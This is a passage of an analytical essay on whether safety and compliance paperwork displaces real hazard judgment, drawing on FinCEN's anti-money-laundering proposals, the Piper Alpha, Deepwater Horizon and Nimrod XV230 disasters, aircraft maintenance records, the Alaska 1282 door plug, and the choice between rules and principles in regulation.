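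The terms "significant" and "systemic" are also as open to interpretation as "effective" in the American sentencing guidelines, which companies and their advisers largely defined for themselves. Like the guidelines, the proposal gives banks a legal reason to build a programme that looks good on paper. FinCEN expects this and says it does not intend to permit "paper programs" that meet the requirements on their face. Its example of a badly designed programme is one in which a bank's own tests show that a new type of customer is high risk, but the bank keeps treating that customer as low risk. Examiners would need to look past the documents to catch such a bank, without returning to the habits that produced defensive filing.

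Financial firms that commented on FinCEN's earlier draft, published in 2024 and now withdrawn, said its required risk assessment would become a "check-the-box" exercise for firms that already assessed their risks. They also said examiners might punish a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers. The new version addresses the second complaint by adopting wording from a 2020 law that firms should put more resources into higher-risk customers "rather than" lower-risk ones. It still requires each firm to document its risk assessment.

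Cheaper technology could reduce defensive reporting or increase it. FinCEN encourages banks to try machine learning and generative AI, and promises that responsible experiments will not by themselves increase a bank's risk of serious action. Software that finds suspicious patterns gives banks better information about which transactions to report. Software that drafts reports cuts the cost of a needless report to almost nothing, so by Takáts's reasoning banks should file more of them, unless investigators' own software improves as fast.

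The comment period on the proposal closed on 9 June 2026. The OCC and two other regulators had published matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The law firm Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals on 26 October. The FDIC (2026), a bank regulator, reports that FinCEN issued a further proposal on 17 November, on banks' checks on their customers, with 60 days for comment after publication.

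If the rules take effect, a fall in the number of reports alone will not show that they worked, because banks that had stopped looking would also file fewer. Investigators would also have to find a larger share of the reports useful, and cases like Bank of America's would have to become rarer. The timing of that fine may not help the rules succeed. The Treasury imposed it for wilful and long-lasting failures, which the proposed rules would also punish, but if Fox was right about how news of a penalty spreads, many compliance officers will remember only that a bank paid $1.2 billion for not reporting enough.

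## Offshore oil: safety documents and major accidents

Offshore oil companies must also produce many documents, and a mistake on a platform can kill most of its crew within hours. Official investigators studied two offshore disasters in enough detail to help show whether documents had replaced hazard control. The earlier disaster, on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, led Britain to require safety cases offshore. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

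### Two permits for one pump

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea about 110 miles from Aberdeen, and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Anyone doing maintenance on the platform needed a written permit to work. The permits came from a central point so that jobs would not conflict (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Two permits covered the spare pump, one for repairing it and one for testing its relief valve. Workers had removed the valve and loosely fitted a blank plate in its place. They had not finished by the end of the shift, so their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. At the handover, the outgoing shift mentioned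 the pump but not the valve. Neither permit referred to the other, and staff had probably filed them in different places. When the pump in use failed that night, the control room operators knew only about the repair permit. They started the spare pump, and flammable liquid leaked past the plate and caught fire.

Part of this was ordinary rule-breaking. Supervisors were supposed to return permits to the operations representative in person, but they often left the permits on a desk. Following the rule would have meant speaking to someone who could have warned the next shift. Other rules were missing. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports that Cullen told a conference in 2013 that there was "no clear procedure for shift handovers" and that the permit system was inadequate even before people departed from it. Neither failure is an example of crowding out, because people were skipping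 the paperwork, and nothing suggests that filling in permits distracted anyone from the missing valve.

False assurance is more plausible among the managers. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems, and managers assumed from this that all was well without checking for themselves. They had reason to doubt it, because nine months earlier a rigger had died after a night shift improvised a lifting job without the extra permit it needed. The company pleaded guilty over his death, but practice on the platform did not improve. In a 2018 speech, Cullen said the inquiry into the rigger's death had not examined the quality of handovers. The permit system may have reassured the managers, but managers who paid little attention would have behaved the same way.

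The deaths in the living quarters come closer to a case of procedure crowding out judgment. Many of the crew went there to await evacuation, as they had been trained to do, and 81 died from smoke while waiting for instructions that never came. Survivors found their own way to the sea, some by jumping from a great height. Following the procedure may have kept people from deciding for themselves to leave. But the procedure relied on someone giving the next order, and Cullen thought that an order to escape by any means might have saved many of them. The platform had also held only 13 evacuation drills in one six-month period, when the rules required one a week.

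### Why Britain chose safety cases

Consultants warned Occidental's managers in writing in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. A report in early 1988 warned that such a fire could weaken the platform's structure within 10 to 15 minutes. The managers thought such a fire wouldn't happen and rejected fireproofing and undersea isolation valves as impractical. Cullen criticised them for relying on opinion without assessing the hazards systematically. Requiring more documentation might have helped here if it had forced the managers to work out what a fire would do and defend their answer.

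John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament that his department had regularly inspected Piper Alpha and had successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of the faults it found (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen thought the inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, a Labour MP, said the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that it now had 60 inspectors in all.

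Cullen made 106 recommendations, including that every operator submit a safety case covering its management system, its control of major hazards, and its arrangements for refuge and escape. A new installation would not be allowed to start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The operator would then audit whether it was following its own system, and the regulator would check those audits.

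In a later lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996) explained why he had not simply recommended more detailed rules. He described a mining disaster of 1862, when a broken beam blocked a colliery's only shaft and 204 men suffocated. Parliament then required two outlets from every seam, a good rule for a danger with one obvious remedy. Major accidents on a modern installation usually happen only when several things go wrong together, and the same combination is unlikely to recur. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and can weaken the operator's sense of responsibility.

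Critics of regulation often confuse laws that specify how a company must look for hazards with laws that specify the precautions themselves, but Cullen also distinguished between them. He was mainly wary of the second kind, though he still wanted to keep some detailed rules on precautions. The safety case regulations require operators to identify all major hazards and reduce the risks to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 judgment, an owner can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

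An operator that departs from its own safety case can be prosecuted, much as California's SB 53 binds an AI developer to its own framework. By November 1995 the regulator had accepted a safety case for every British installation. *Deepwater aftermath*, a page by the risk consultancy Risktec, lists early difficulties, including excessive complexity, too much reliance on numerical risk estimates and too little involvement of the workforce. Under those conditions, a safety case could become paperwork for specialists.

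### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven men died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico.

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) covered all the company's operations in the Gulf. The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility read the plan after the explosion. According to the group's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the plan included sea lions, seals, sea otters and walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, and had no information on coping with a deepwater blowout. The federal government had nevertheless approved it.

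The plan gave false assurance and fits Clarke's idea of a fantasy document. Stricter adherence would not have helped, because the plan contained nothing to follow in a deepwater blowout. By approving it, the government treated it as evidence that BP could respond to a large spill. The walruses are a useful clue because a reader with basic knowledge of the Gulf should have noticed them. A better plan might have reduced the pollution, but it would not have prevented the blowout or saved the 11 men.

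### Injury rates and blowout risk

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) about the blowout, argues that oil companies confused two kinds of safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls and crushed fingers, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping oil, gas and other dangerous substances contained. In Future Media Training's *Learnings from the Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, he says that people in the Gulf thought of personal safety whenever anyone mentioned safety, and so gave little attention to major hazards.

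Personal safety and process safety need different measures. A large company has enough minor injuries to compare one month with the next, but it may drill for years without a blowout. Better gloves and handrails can lower the injury rate, but that rate doesn't measure the condition of the cement at the bottom of a well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that BP's corporate policies focused on production, personal safety and measures of past harm, and that individual performance plans lacked measures of process safety. If managers' rewards depended on those plans, the multitask model would predict that they put their effort into preventing minor injuries.

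Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig on the day of the explosion. While the crew carried out a dangerous operation on the well, the visitors discussed working at height and hand injuries, according to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*. This looks like diversion rather than ordinary rule-breaking, because a company could have followed every rule about gloves and ladders without making a blowout less likely.

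However, when the tour passed through the drillers' cabin during the operation, Daun Winslow, a Transocean executive, saw that the crew were confused about something and asked two senior colleagues to stay and help. Even if the executives had cared less about hand injuries, they might still have left the well to the drillers rather than asking about it. To show that injury programmes crowd out attention to wells, a researcher would need to compare companies with similar wells and different injury programmes, or track what managers discussed before and after a programme began.

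### The test that failed

During the tour, the crew was running a negative pressure test, the only test that could show whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. The fullest account comes from the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate.

During drilling, a column of heavy mud holds back the oil and gas. The crew were about to replace much of it with lighter seawater and leave, so they first tested whether the cement would hold without the mud. They pumped seawater down a pipe to reduce the pressure inside the well, let fluid out until the pressure fell to zero, and closed the pipe. If the cement was sound, the pressure would stay at zero rather than rise as fluid leaked in.

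| Attempt | Lowest pressure reached (psi) | Pressure after closing (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| First, on the drill pipe | 260 | 1,262 |
| Second, on the drill pipe | 0 | 773 |
| Third, letting fluid out through a side pipe | Almost 0 | 1,400 on the drill pipe |
| Last, measured on the side pipe | 0 | 0 on the side pipe, still 1,400 on the drill pipe |

The side pipe, the kill line, connected to the same well, so both pipes should have shown the same pressure. The chief counsel's team compared them to two straws in one glass. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, attributed the 1,400 psi reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pressed on the well below. Every industry expert the investigators asked said no such effect exists. Anderson died in the explosion, and Transocean disputes the witnesses' account. The group watched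 the kill line for 30 minutes and decided the well had passed.

Few written rules covered the test, so it is hard to blame this on too many rules. BP and Transocean had no standard procedure for the test, and neither did the industry. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, did not require the test. One expert had to consult an academic text for a description of how to do it. Transocean did not train its crews to interpret the results, and the final written instruction was only to conduct the test. Nobody had written down how much fluid to expect, what counted as a pass or what to do after a failure. A written requirement for zero pressure on every pipe would have given a doubtful crew member something to cite.

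The choice of the kill line for the test might support the opposite view. BP's permit application said that the crew would run the test there, and witnesses recalled that Don Vidrine, one of BP's two managers on the rig, insisted on it. If he did so only to match the permit, a formally correct test displaced a reading that should have stopped the work. The chief counsel's team thought this unlikely to be his only reason. The crew had already run the first test on the drill pipe despite the permit, and BP had departed from the permit in other ways. Vidrine talked about the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it funny, which suggests that it worried him.

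Each safeguard also gave people a reason to relax about another. BP's engineers declared the cement a success because the expected amount of fluid had come back up the well, and they skipped a further evaluation because they assumed the pressure test would catch any fault. Cullen thought the drillers then treated the test as a routine confirmation that the cement had worked. In *Disastrous Decisions*, Hopkins describes this as a failure of defence in depth, the practice of using several independent barriers so that one can fail safely. The false assurance came more from the belief that the cement had worked than from a completed form.

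### When following a rule added to the danger

Two other decisions that day show how rules can contribute to an accident without crowding out judgment. The crew needed a buffer fluid, called a spacer, to keep the mud and seawater apart. BP used about 454 barrels of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, although 200 barrels is usually enough. Investigators found no evidence that anyone in the industry had ever used or tested this mixture as a spacer. BP chose it because the company would otherwise have had to ship the leftovers ashore as hazardous waste. BP reasoned that once the leftovers had passed through the well, an exemption for drilling fluids allowed the crew to dump them in the sea.

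The mixture may then have clogged the kill line, which would explain the false zero reading. The waste rule gave BP a reason to make an unusual choice, and BP did not analyse the risks, although nothing prevented it from testing the fluid first. This resembles distorted assessment because a costly rule affected how people handled a hazard, but nobody altered a finding to avoid the rule.

When mud shot out of the well that evening, the crew sent the flow into a device that separates gas from mud, but they should have sent it overboard. The chief counsel's team concluded that the crew had generally followed Transocean's handbook. One passage in the handbook told them to send large flows overboard, but the numbered procedure for gas recommended this only at the ninth step. The first explosion came six to nine minutes after the mud appeared, so following the numbered steps more strictly would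 not have helped. The crew may have relied on the handbook when they could have seen for themselves that the flow was too large, but the men who could have confirmed this died. Sending the flow overboard might only have delayed the explosion.

The near-disaster at Snorre A, a Norwegian platform operated by Statoil, was closer to a case of plain rule-breaking. On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well and rose through the seabed beneath the platform. Norway's regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, found 28 breaches of its regulations, including failures to follow Statoil's own governing documents, poor risk assessment and inadequate barriers in the well. Following the rules more strictly would have reduced the danger. Nobody died, partly because the crew made heavy mud from materials on board and pumped it into the well. Their response supports the view that experts must be able to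 adapt, but they had to improvise because people had neglected the rules during planning.

### Did safety cases reduce major accidents?

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission recommended that the United States adopt an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. Hopkins notes in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that many Australian jurisdictions had already adopted safety cases for hazardous industries. Supporters expect a company to think harder about hazards when it has to find them itself. John Crum, an Apache oil executive who had worked in British waters, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety*, 2010) that an operator has no excuse when things go wrong, "because you're the one who wrote the plan".

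William Reilly, the Commission's co-chair, said that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*. But fatality rates include single deaths from falls and other personal accidents, so they may not be a good measure of explosion risk, as Hopkins's distinction implies. The two regions also differ in more than their safety rules.

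Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, drew the opposite conclusion, writing that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she had not substantiated this and that published North Sea data did not support it. Comparing industries is a poor test of safety cases in any case, because drilling for oil is more dangerous than most work and governments tend to require safety cases where the dangers are greatest.

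A comparison of British waters before and after the reform would be fairer, but major accidents are too rare for it to tell us much. Suppose that, under the old rules, Britain could expect one disaster like Piper Alpha every 25 years. If safety cases made no difference, the chance of having no such disaster in the next 25 years would be about 37%. It would take about 75 years without a disaster for that chance to fall to 5%. Britain also made other changes after 1988, including a strict rule on emergency shutdown valves, so even a convincing improvement might not be due to safety cases.

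Warning events would be a better measure than major accidents because they happen more often. Reilly's Commission found 79 losses of well control in the Gulf over ten years, which would be enough to compare rates between periods or countries if everyone counted them the same way. The comparison could show whether safety cases reduced the conditions that lead to disasters, but not whether they helped crews escape.

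Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed bringing safety cases to the United States. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Steinzor (2011) points out that these plans typically run to several hundred pages, and that only company officials, regulators and sometimes workers' representatives may read one in full. She told the magazine Hazards that secret plans had no place in American regulation. She also objected to companies demonstrating that their rigs would kill no more than a certain number of workers, and wanted the government to require the best available fail-safe equipment.

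Her objection to secrecy is strong, because outsiders cannot find errors like the walruses if they cannot read the plan. Her worry that companies would set their own acceptable level of risk is weaker in practice, since British regulators now rely less on cost-benefit calculations and more on whether a company follows good industry practice. The Center for Progressive Reform, which shared her view, argued that the United States could do better with well-funded regulators whose mission was to crack down on bad actors. Supporters of safety cases also want capable regulators, since a weak regulator could accept a bad safety case, just as the American government approved BP's spill plan.

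The United States took a middle course. Its new rules require offshore companies to run safety and environmental management systems, which borrow many principles from safety cases (Weaver, 2014, *The Role of the Regulator*). Mandatory equipment would make safety depend less on the quality of a plan, but crews would still need judgment. The Deepwater Horizon had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that could seal the well. By the time the crew recognised the danger and tried to use it, gas had almost certainly passed above it and was rising towards the rig.

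## Aviation: the Nimrod safety case and maintenance by the manual

British regulations began to require safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002, years after offshore operators had to start writing them. The Nimrod MR2, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, had one by 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

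### A hot pipe close to the fuel

Haddon-Cave (2013) described the Nimrod's last flight in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew had two warnings, one for fire. They carried out emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier crew saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic fire suppression.

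Three design decisions had brought fuel and heat together. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air to start the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew on the same duct, which therefore stayed hot throughout a flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. An overfilled tank could now spill fuel through a valve just ahead of the compartment that held the duct. The fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage, seep in through the joints and reach pipes at 400 degrees.

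Haddon-Cave thought an overflow like this was the most likely source of the fuel, and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely. If it was an overflow, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. After the review, the Ministry of Defence set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* points out that mechanics had maintained XV230 correctly and the crew had flown it correctly. Following the manuals more closely would not have saved it. Somebody had to look at the design as a whole and ask where spilt fuel would go, which the safety case was supposed to ensure.

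### How the fire hazard became "tolerable"

Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations that worked on the safety case. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, compiled the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

| | Role | Main failings, according to Haddon-Cave |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identified and assessed the hazards | Left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
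| Ministry of Defence team | Managed the project and judged the remaining hazards | Gave the task to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully and did not follow its own safety plan |
| QinetiQ | Advised the ministry independently | Approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports |

BAE Systems left hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that the job was finished. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the parties signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then worked through the outstanding hazards and graded H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that an explosion in that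 compartment had been assessed as "improbable".

The wrong grade let the aircraft keep flying, which resembles distorted assessment, but Haddon-Cave attributed it to sloppiness and complacency, not to a wish to avoid whatever a worse grade would have required. BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is a fair point about the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared, but it does not explain why so many hazards were still open.

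The compilers also made factual errors that people who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. They recorded that the compartment had fire detection and suppression systems, but it had neither. They wrote that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, and they counted on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition. They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. At that rate, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have one leak a century. The Military Aviation Authority, citing the review, gives figures of 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. Hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed.

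Haddon-Cave traced these failings to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people compiling the safety case thought they were writing down something they already knew. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one fire in 100,000 hours (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the hours flown). For a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year, that is one fire every ten years. The Nimrod's record also included years before it had permanent refuelling equipment, and the aircraft was ageing and flying more missions. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

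### Did the safety case displace judgment?

Much of this was ordinary rule-breaking. The ministry's team departed from its own safety plan, and QinetiQ's approval breached the relevant regulations and standards. If both had followed the rules, somebody would have read the reports and seen that H73 was open.

The evidence of false assurance is unusually good, because people approved documents they had not read and then relied on that approval. The fictitious fire suppression system may have done particular harm, because an engineer who believed in it had less reason to think hard about a fire in that compartment.

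Pressure to save money also diverted people's attention, mostly more than paperwork did. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a ministry preoccupied with saving money. Its logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while it went through repeated reorganisations and supported wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A former senior RAF officer told him that ambitious people had once needed to manage airworthiness well, but that by 2004 their careers depended on controlling their budgets. Haddon-Cave concluded that two senior members of the Nimrod team gave the safety case itself less attention than it needed because they were busy delivering cuts.

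The ministry had also ignored warnings before it had to produce a safety case. In July 1998 a review team reported low staffing, declining experience and overstretch in the Nimrod force, and asked for "highly attentive" management to keep the aircraft safe. Officials dismissed its concerns as emotive "crew-room level" comment. Managers who rejected that report might well have missed the duct even if nobody had asked them for a safety case. The design flaws had gone uncorrected for decades, so there is little sign that the paperwork replaced a search for hazards that would have found them.

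Hindsight affects this case less than most, because anyone who read the reports in 2004 could have counted the hazards that were still open. Haddon-Cave did know which pipe had started the fire, and that made hazard H73 stand out when it might not have in 2004.

### "Risk cases" and other remedies

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod was typical of a military system that had come to produce "paper safety", and he listed a dozen common faults in its safety cases. The documents were too long, sometimes so that consultants could justify an invoice, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, which is dilution within a single document. The writers were often outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors then checked the process rather than the substance, and the finished safety case sat unused. The Nimrod's was fully accessible from only one computer terminal,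 at a BAE Systems site.

Haddon-Cave was especially worried that safety cases were self-fulfilling. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the claim that the system is safe at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below. People who start from that claim tend to look for support for it rather than for ways the aircraft could kill its crew. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams yards long, and he warned of a "false comfort in complexity". He also cited Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who observed that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one.

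Haddon-Cave noted that Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Each should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind everyone that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

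The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009), *Nimrod Review*, but rejected his proposed new name for the safety case. According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the defence secretary rejected it because "safety case" was a familiar term in the armed forces and civilian industry, a new term would cause confusion, and the ministry could achieve the same purpose without one. Haddon-Cave had a point about how a title can frame a task, but a better title would probably not have saved XV230, because the people who approved the safety case had not read it.

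The other remedies have had mixed results. In 2012 the audit panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter. People with safety duties said that the new aviation regulations were more concise and easier to find, although the first batch had created a "bow wave" of work for them. The Military Aviation Authority later commissioned a study of safety cases, completed in 2016, after recognising that too many were still collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting it. The authority's manual now reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of faults, as does an inspectors' guide from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

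### What a mechanic's signature can hide

XV230's mechanics had done their work correctly, but mechanics elsewhere often depart from the manual. For *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000) asked technicians at four maintenance organisations about a task they had recently done, and 34% said they had not followed the official procedure. Common reasons were that they knew an easier or quicker way.

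McDonald and colleagues describe a double standard. Officially, a mechanic follows the manual for every task, but unofficially he must also use his experience to get the aircraft out on time. When he finishes, he signs a record that he followed the manual, so his managers have no evidence that anything in it needs to change.

Suppose mechanics fit the same pump 100 times. In 60 cases they follow the manual, which puts two steps in an awkward order that often leaves a seal pinched. In the other 40 they reverse the steps. After every job, the mechanic signs that they followed the manual.

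| | Pumps fitted | Later leaks | Share that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual followed | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Steps reversed | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| What the records show: manual followed every time | 100 | 7 | 7% |

Managers see only the last row, so they cannot tell that the mechanics have found a better method. The manual stays unchanged, and a newcomer who follows it will pinch more seals. If the mechanics' method were the dangerous one, the records would be just as misleading, because managers would blame the manual for leaks that the shortcut had caused.

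The mechanics in this example still use their judgment about risk, but the organisation does not find out what they have learned, just as investigators cannot tell which transactions a bank officer found suspicious when she reports all of them. Harsher penalties for departing from the manual could make mechanics even less likely to speak up, because suggesting a correction may mean admitting to breaking the rule.

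Not every departure from the manual is an improvement. In a study published in 2000, Alan Hobbs and Ann Williamson surveyed more than 1,300 aircraft mechanics in Australia. More than 30% said they had signed off a task before it was complete, and more than 90% had done a job without the correct tools or equipment. Signing off unfinished work is hard to defend as expert adaptation, because the next shift takes the signature to mean that it can stop checking.

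Hobbs and Williamson distinguish violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, from errors such as forgetting to refit a cap. In *Unsafe acts and unsafe outcomes in aircraft maintenance* (2002), they found that mechanics who reported more violations were also more likely to have been involved in incidents that affected an aircraft. This supports the defenders of written rules, but mechanics reported both the violations and the incidents, and those who are frank about one may also be frank about the other. In *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance* (2003), they analysed 619 safety occurrences reported by maintenance workers and found that memory lapses were associated with fatigue, and rule violations with time pressure. Managers might therefore reduce violations more by changing the schedule than by requiring another signature.

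### The record that Boeing's staff never made

A missing record can be more dangerous than a false one. On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills a doorway the airline does not need as an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found in its 2025 final report that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upwards were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that contractors could repair damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record whenever workers took out a part like this, but nobody created one. The record would have shown later workers that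 the bolts had to go back and prompted an inspection of the finished job. Workers closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it.

Following the rule would very probably have prevented the accident, so this was not crowding out. It is nearly the reverse of the Nimrod case, in which people produced the document without doing the thinking it was supposed to record. At Renton the document would have triggered a physical check, but nobody created it, so the check was missed. Critics who want to cut safety paperwork need to distinguish a form like this from a generic risk assessment that nobody uses.

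The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that staff needed to follow the removal process correctly and consistently. The written instruction was not clear enough for staff to know reliably when a record was necessary, and Boeing had known for years that they had trouble complying with it. Of the 24 people on the factory's door team, only one had ever opened a door plug, and he was on holiday. The NTSB also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing's regulator, for audits and inspections that failed to make the company fix these repeated problems.

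An expert panel convened by the FAA found similar confusion across the company. Congress had ordered the review after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the panel began work in 2023, so it was not investigating the door plug. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people. In February 2024, they reported that Boeing's safety management procedures matched international and FAA frameworks on paper. But the procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which confused employees, and many did not understand their own role in the system. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

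Boeing's documents matched the official framework well, but the staff were still confused, so an outsider could have learned little by comparing the documents with the framework. These findings do not show that the documents distracted anyone from a hazard. Some of the employees the panel interviewed also doubted that they could report safety concerns without retaliation. Such employees are less likely to tell managers that an instruction makes no sense, so managers can go on believing that everyone understands it.

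## Whether principles in place of detailed rules restore judgment

Complex and changing procedures confused Boeing's staff, so an obvious remedy is to cut the detail and state only the aims. Principles-based regulation does this and lets firms choose the means. Its supporters expect firms to think about their hazards if they have to work out their own precautions. Britain's financial regulator promoted the approach heavily in the years before the 2008 crisis, and some of the same arguments have returned in debates over AI.

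### A rule, a principle and what each costs

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, gives stockbroking examples of a rule and a principle. The rule requires a firm to carry out every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day, while the principle requires it to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly.

If a rule sets a deadline for brokers to execute orders up to a certain size, anyone can check compliance from the dates. But some customers would get a better price if the broker spread their order over several days, and a broker who wants to delay can combine small orders until they exceed the limit. A principle requiring brokers to treat customers fairly deals with both problems, though brokers have to guess what an examiner will think is fair. Adding exceptions to the rule would make it fit more cases, but each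 exception brings new definitions and gaps, so beyond a certain point more precise wording makes the law less certain.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice as an economic problem, using "standard" for what Black calls a principle. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when an official or a court judges what somebody did. A rule therefore usually costs more to write, and a principle costs more each time someone has to apply it. The rule is cheaper overall when

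number of times people apply it > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost of applying the principle once.

Suppose a detailed rule costs $2 million more to write than a principle, but each use of the principle costs $1,000 more in advice and argument. The rule becomes cheaper after 2,000 uses. Banks handle far more cash deposits than that, so a fixed $10,000 limit for reporting them makes sense. If a dozen AI developers each released ten models a year, a rule applied once to each model would take almost 17 years to reach 2,000 uses, and it would be out of date long before then.

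Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out in advance, with little effort or expense, what it requires. This counts against principles, because working out what they require takes more effort. But that effort is partly the risk judgment that supporters of principles hope to encourage.

### What Britain's regulator hoped for

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had eleven Principles for Businesses, which included requirements to act with integrity, take due care and treat customers fairly. In 2007 the FSA explained why it was relying on them more. It said detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable financial products, went out of date quickly, and were hard for senior managers and small firms to follow. It also said a large volume of rules could draw attention to the letter of the law and away from its purpose, which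 is close to the complaint about checklist culture.

A 2005 case shows that principles can cover conduct the detailed rules miss. Five Citigroup traders in London built a program that placed sell orders for government bonds across several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No specific rule forbade this, because nobody had imagined it. The FSA used two of its principles, on care and risk management, to fine the bank £4 million and take its £9.96 million profit. An examiner with only a list of specific prohibitions would have had to find the bank compliant.

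Putting principles in a rulebook does not by itself change how people behave. The FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages, partly because European law required detail. Black cites research by David Kershaw, which found that the British and American accounting provisions relevant to Enron's collapse were almost identical, although people described the British system as principles-based and the American one as rules-based. Conversely, the securities regulator in British Columbia could not get its principles into force but still shifted its supervision to focus on outcomes.

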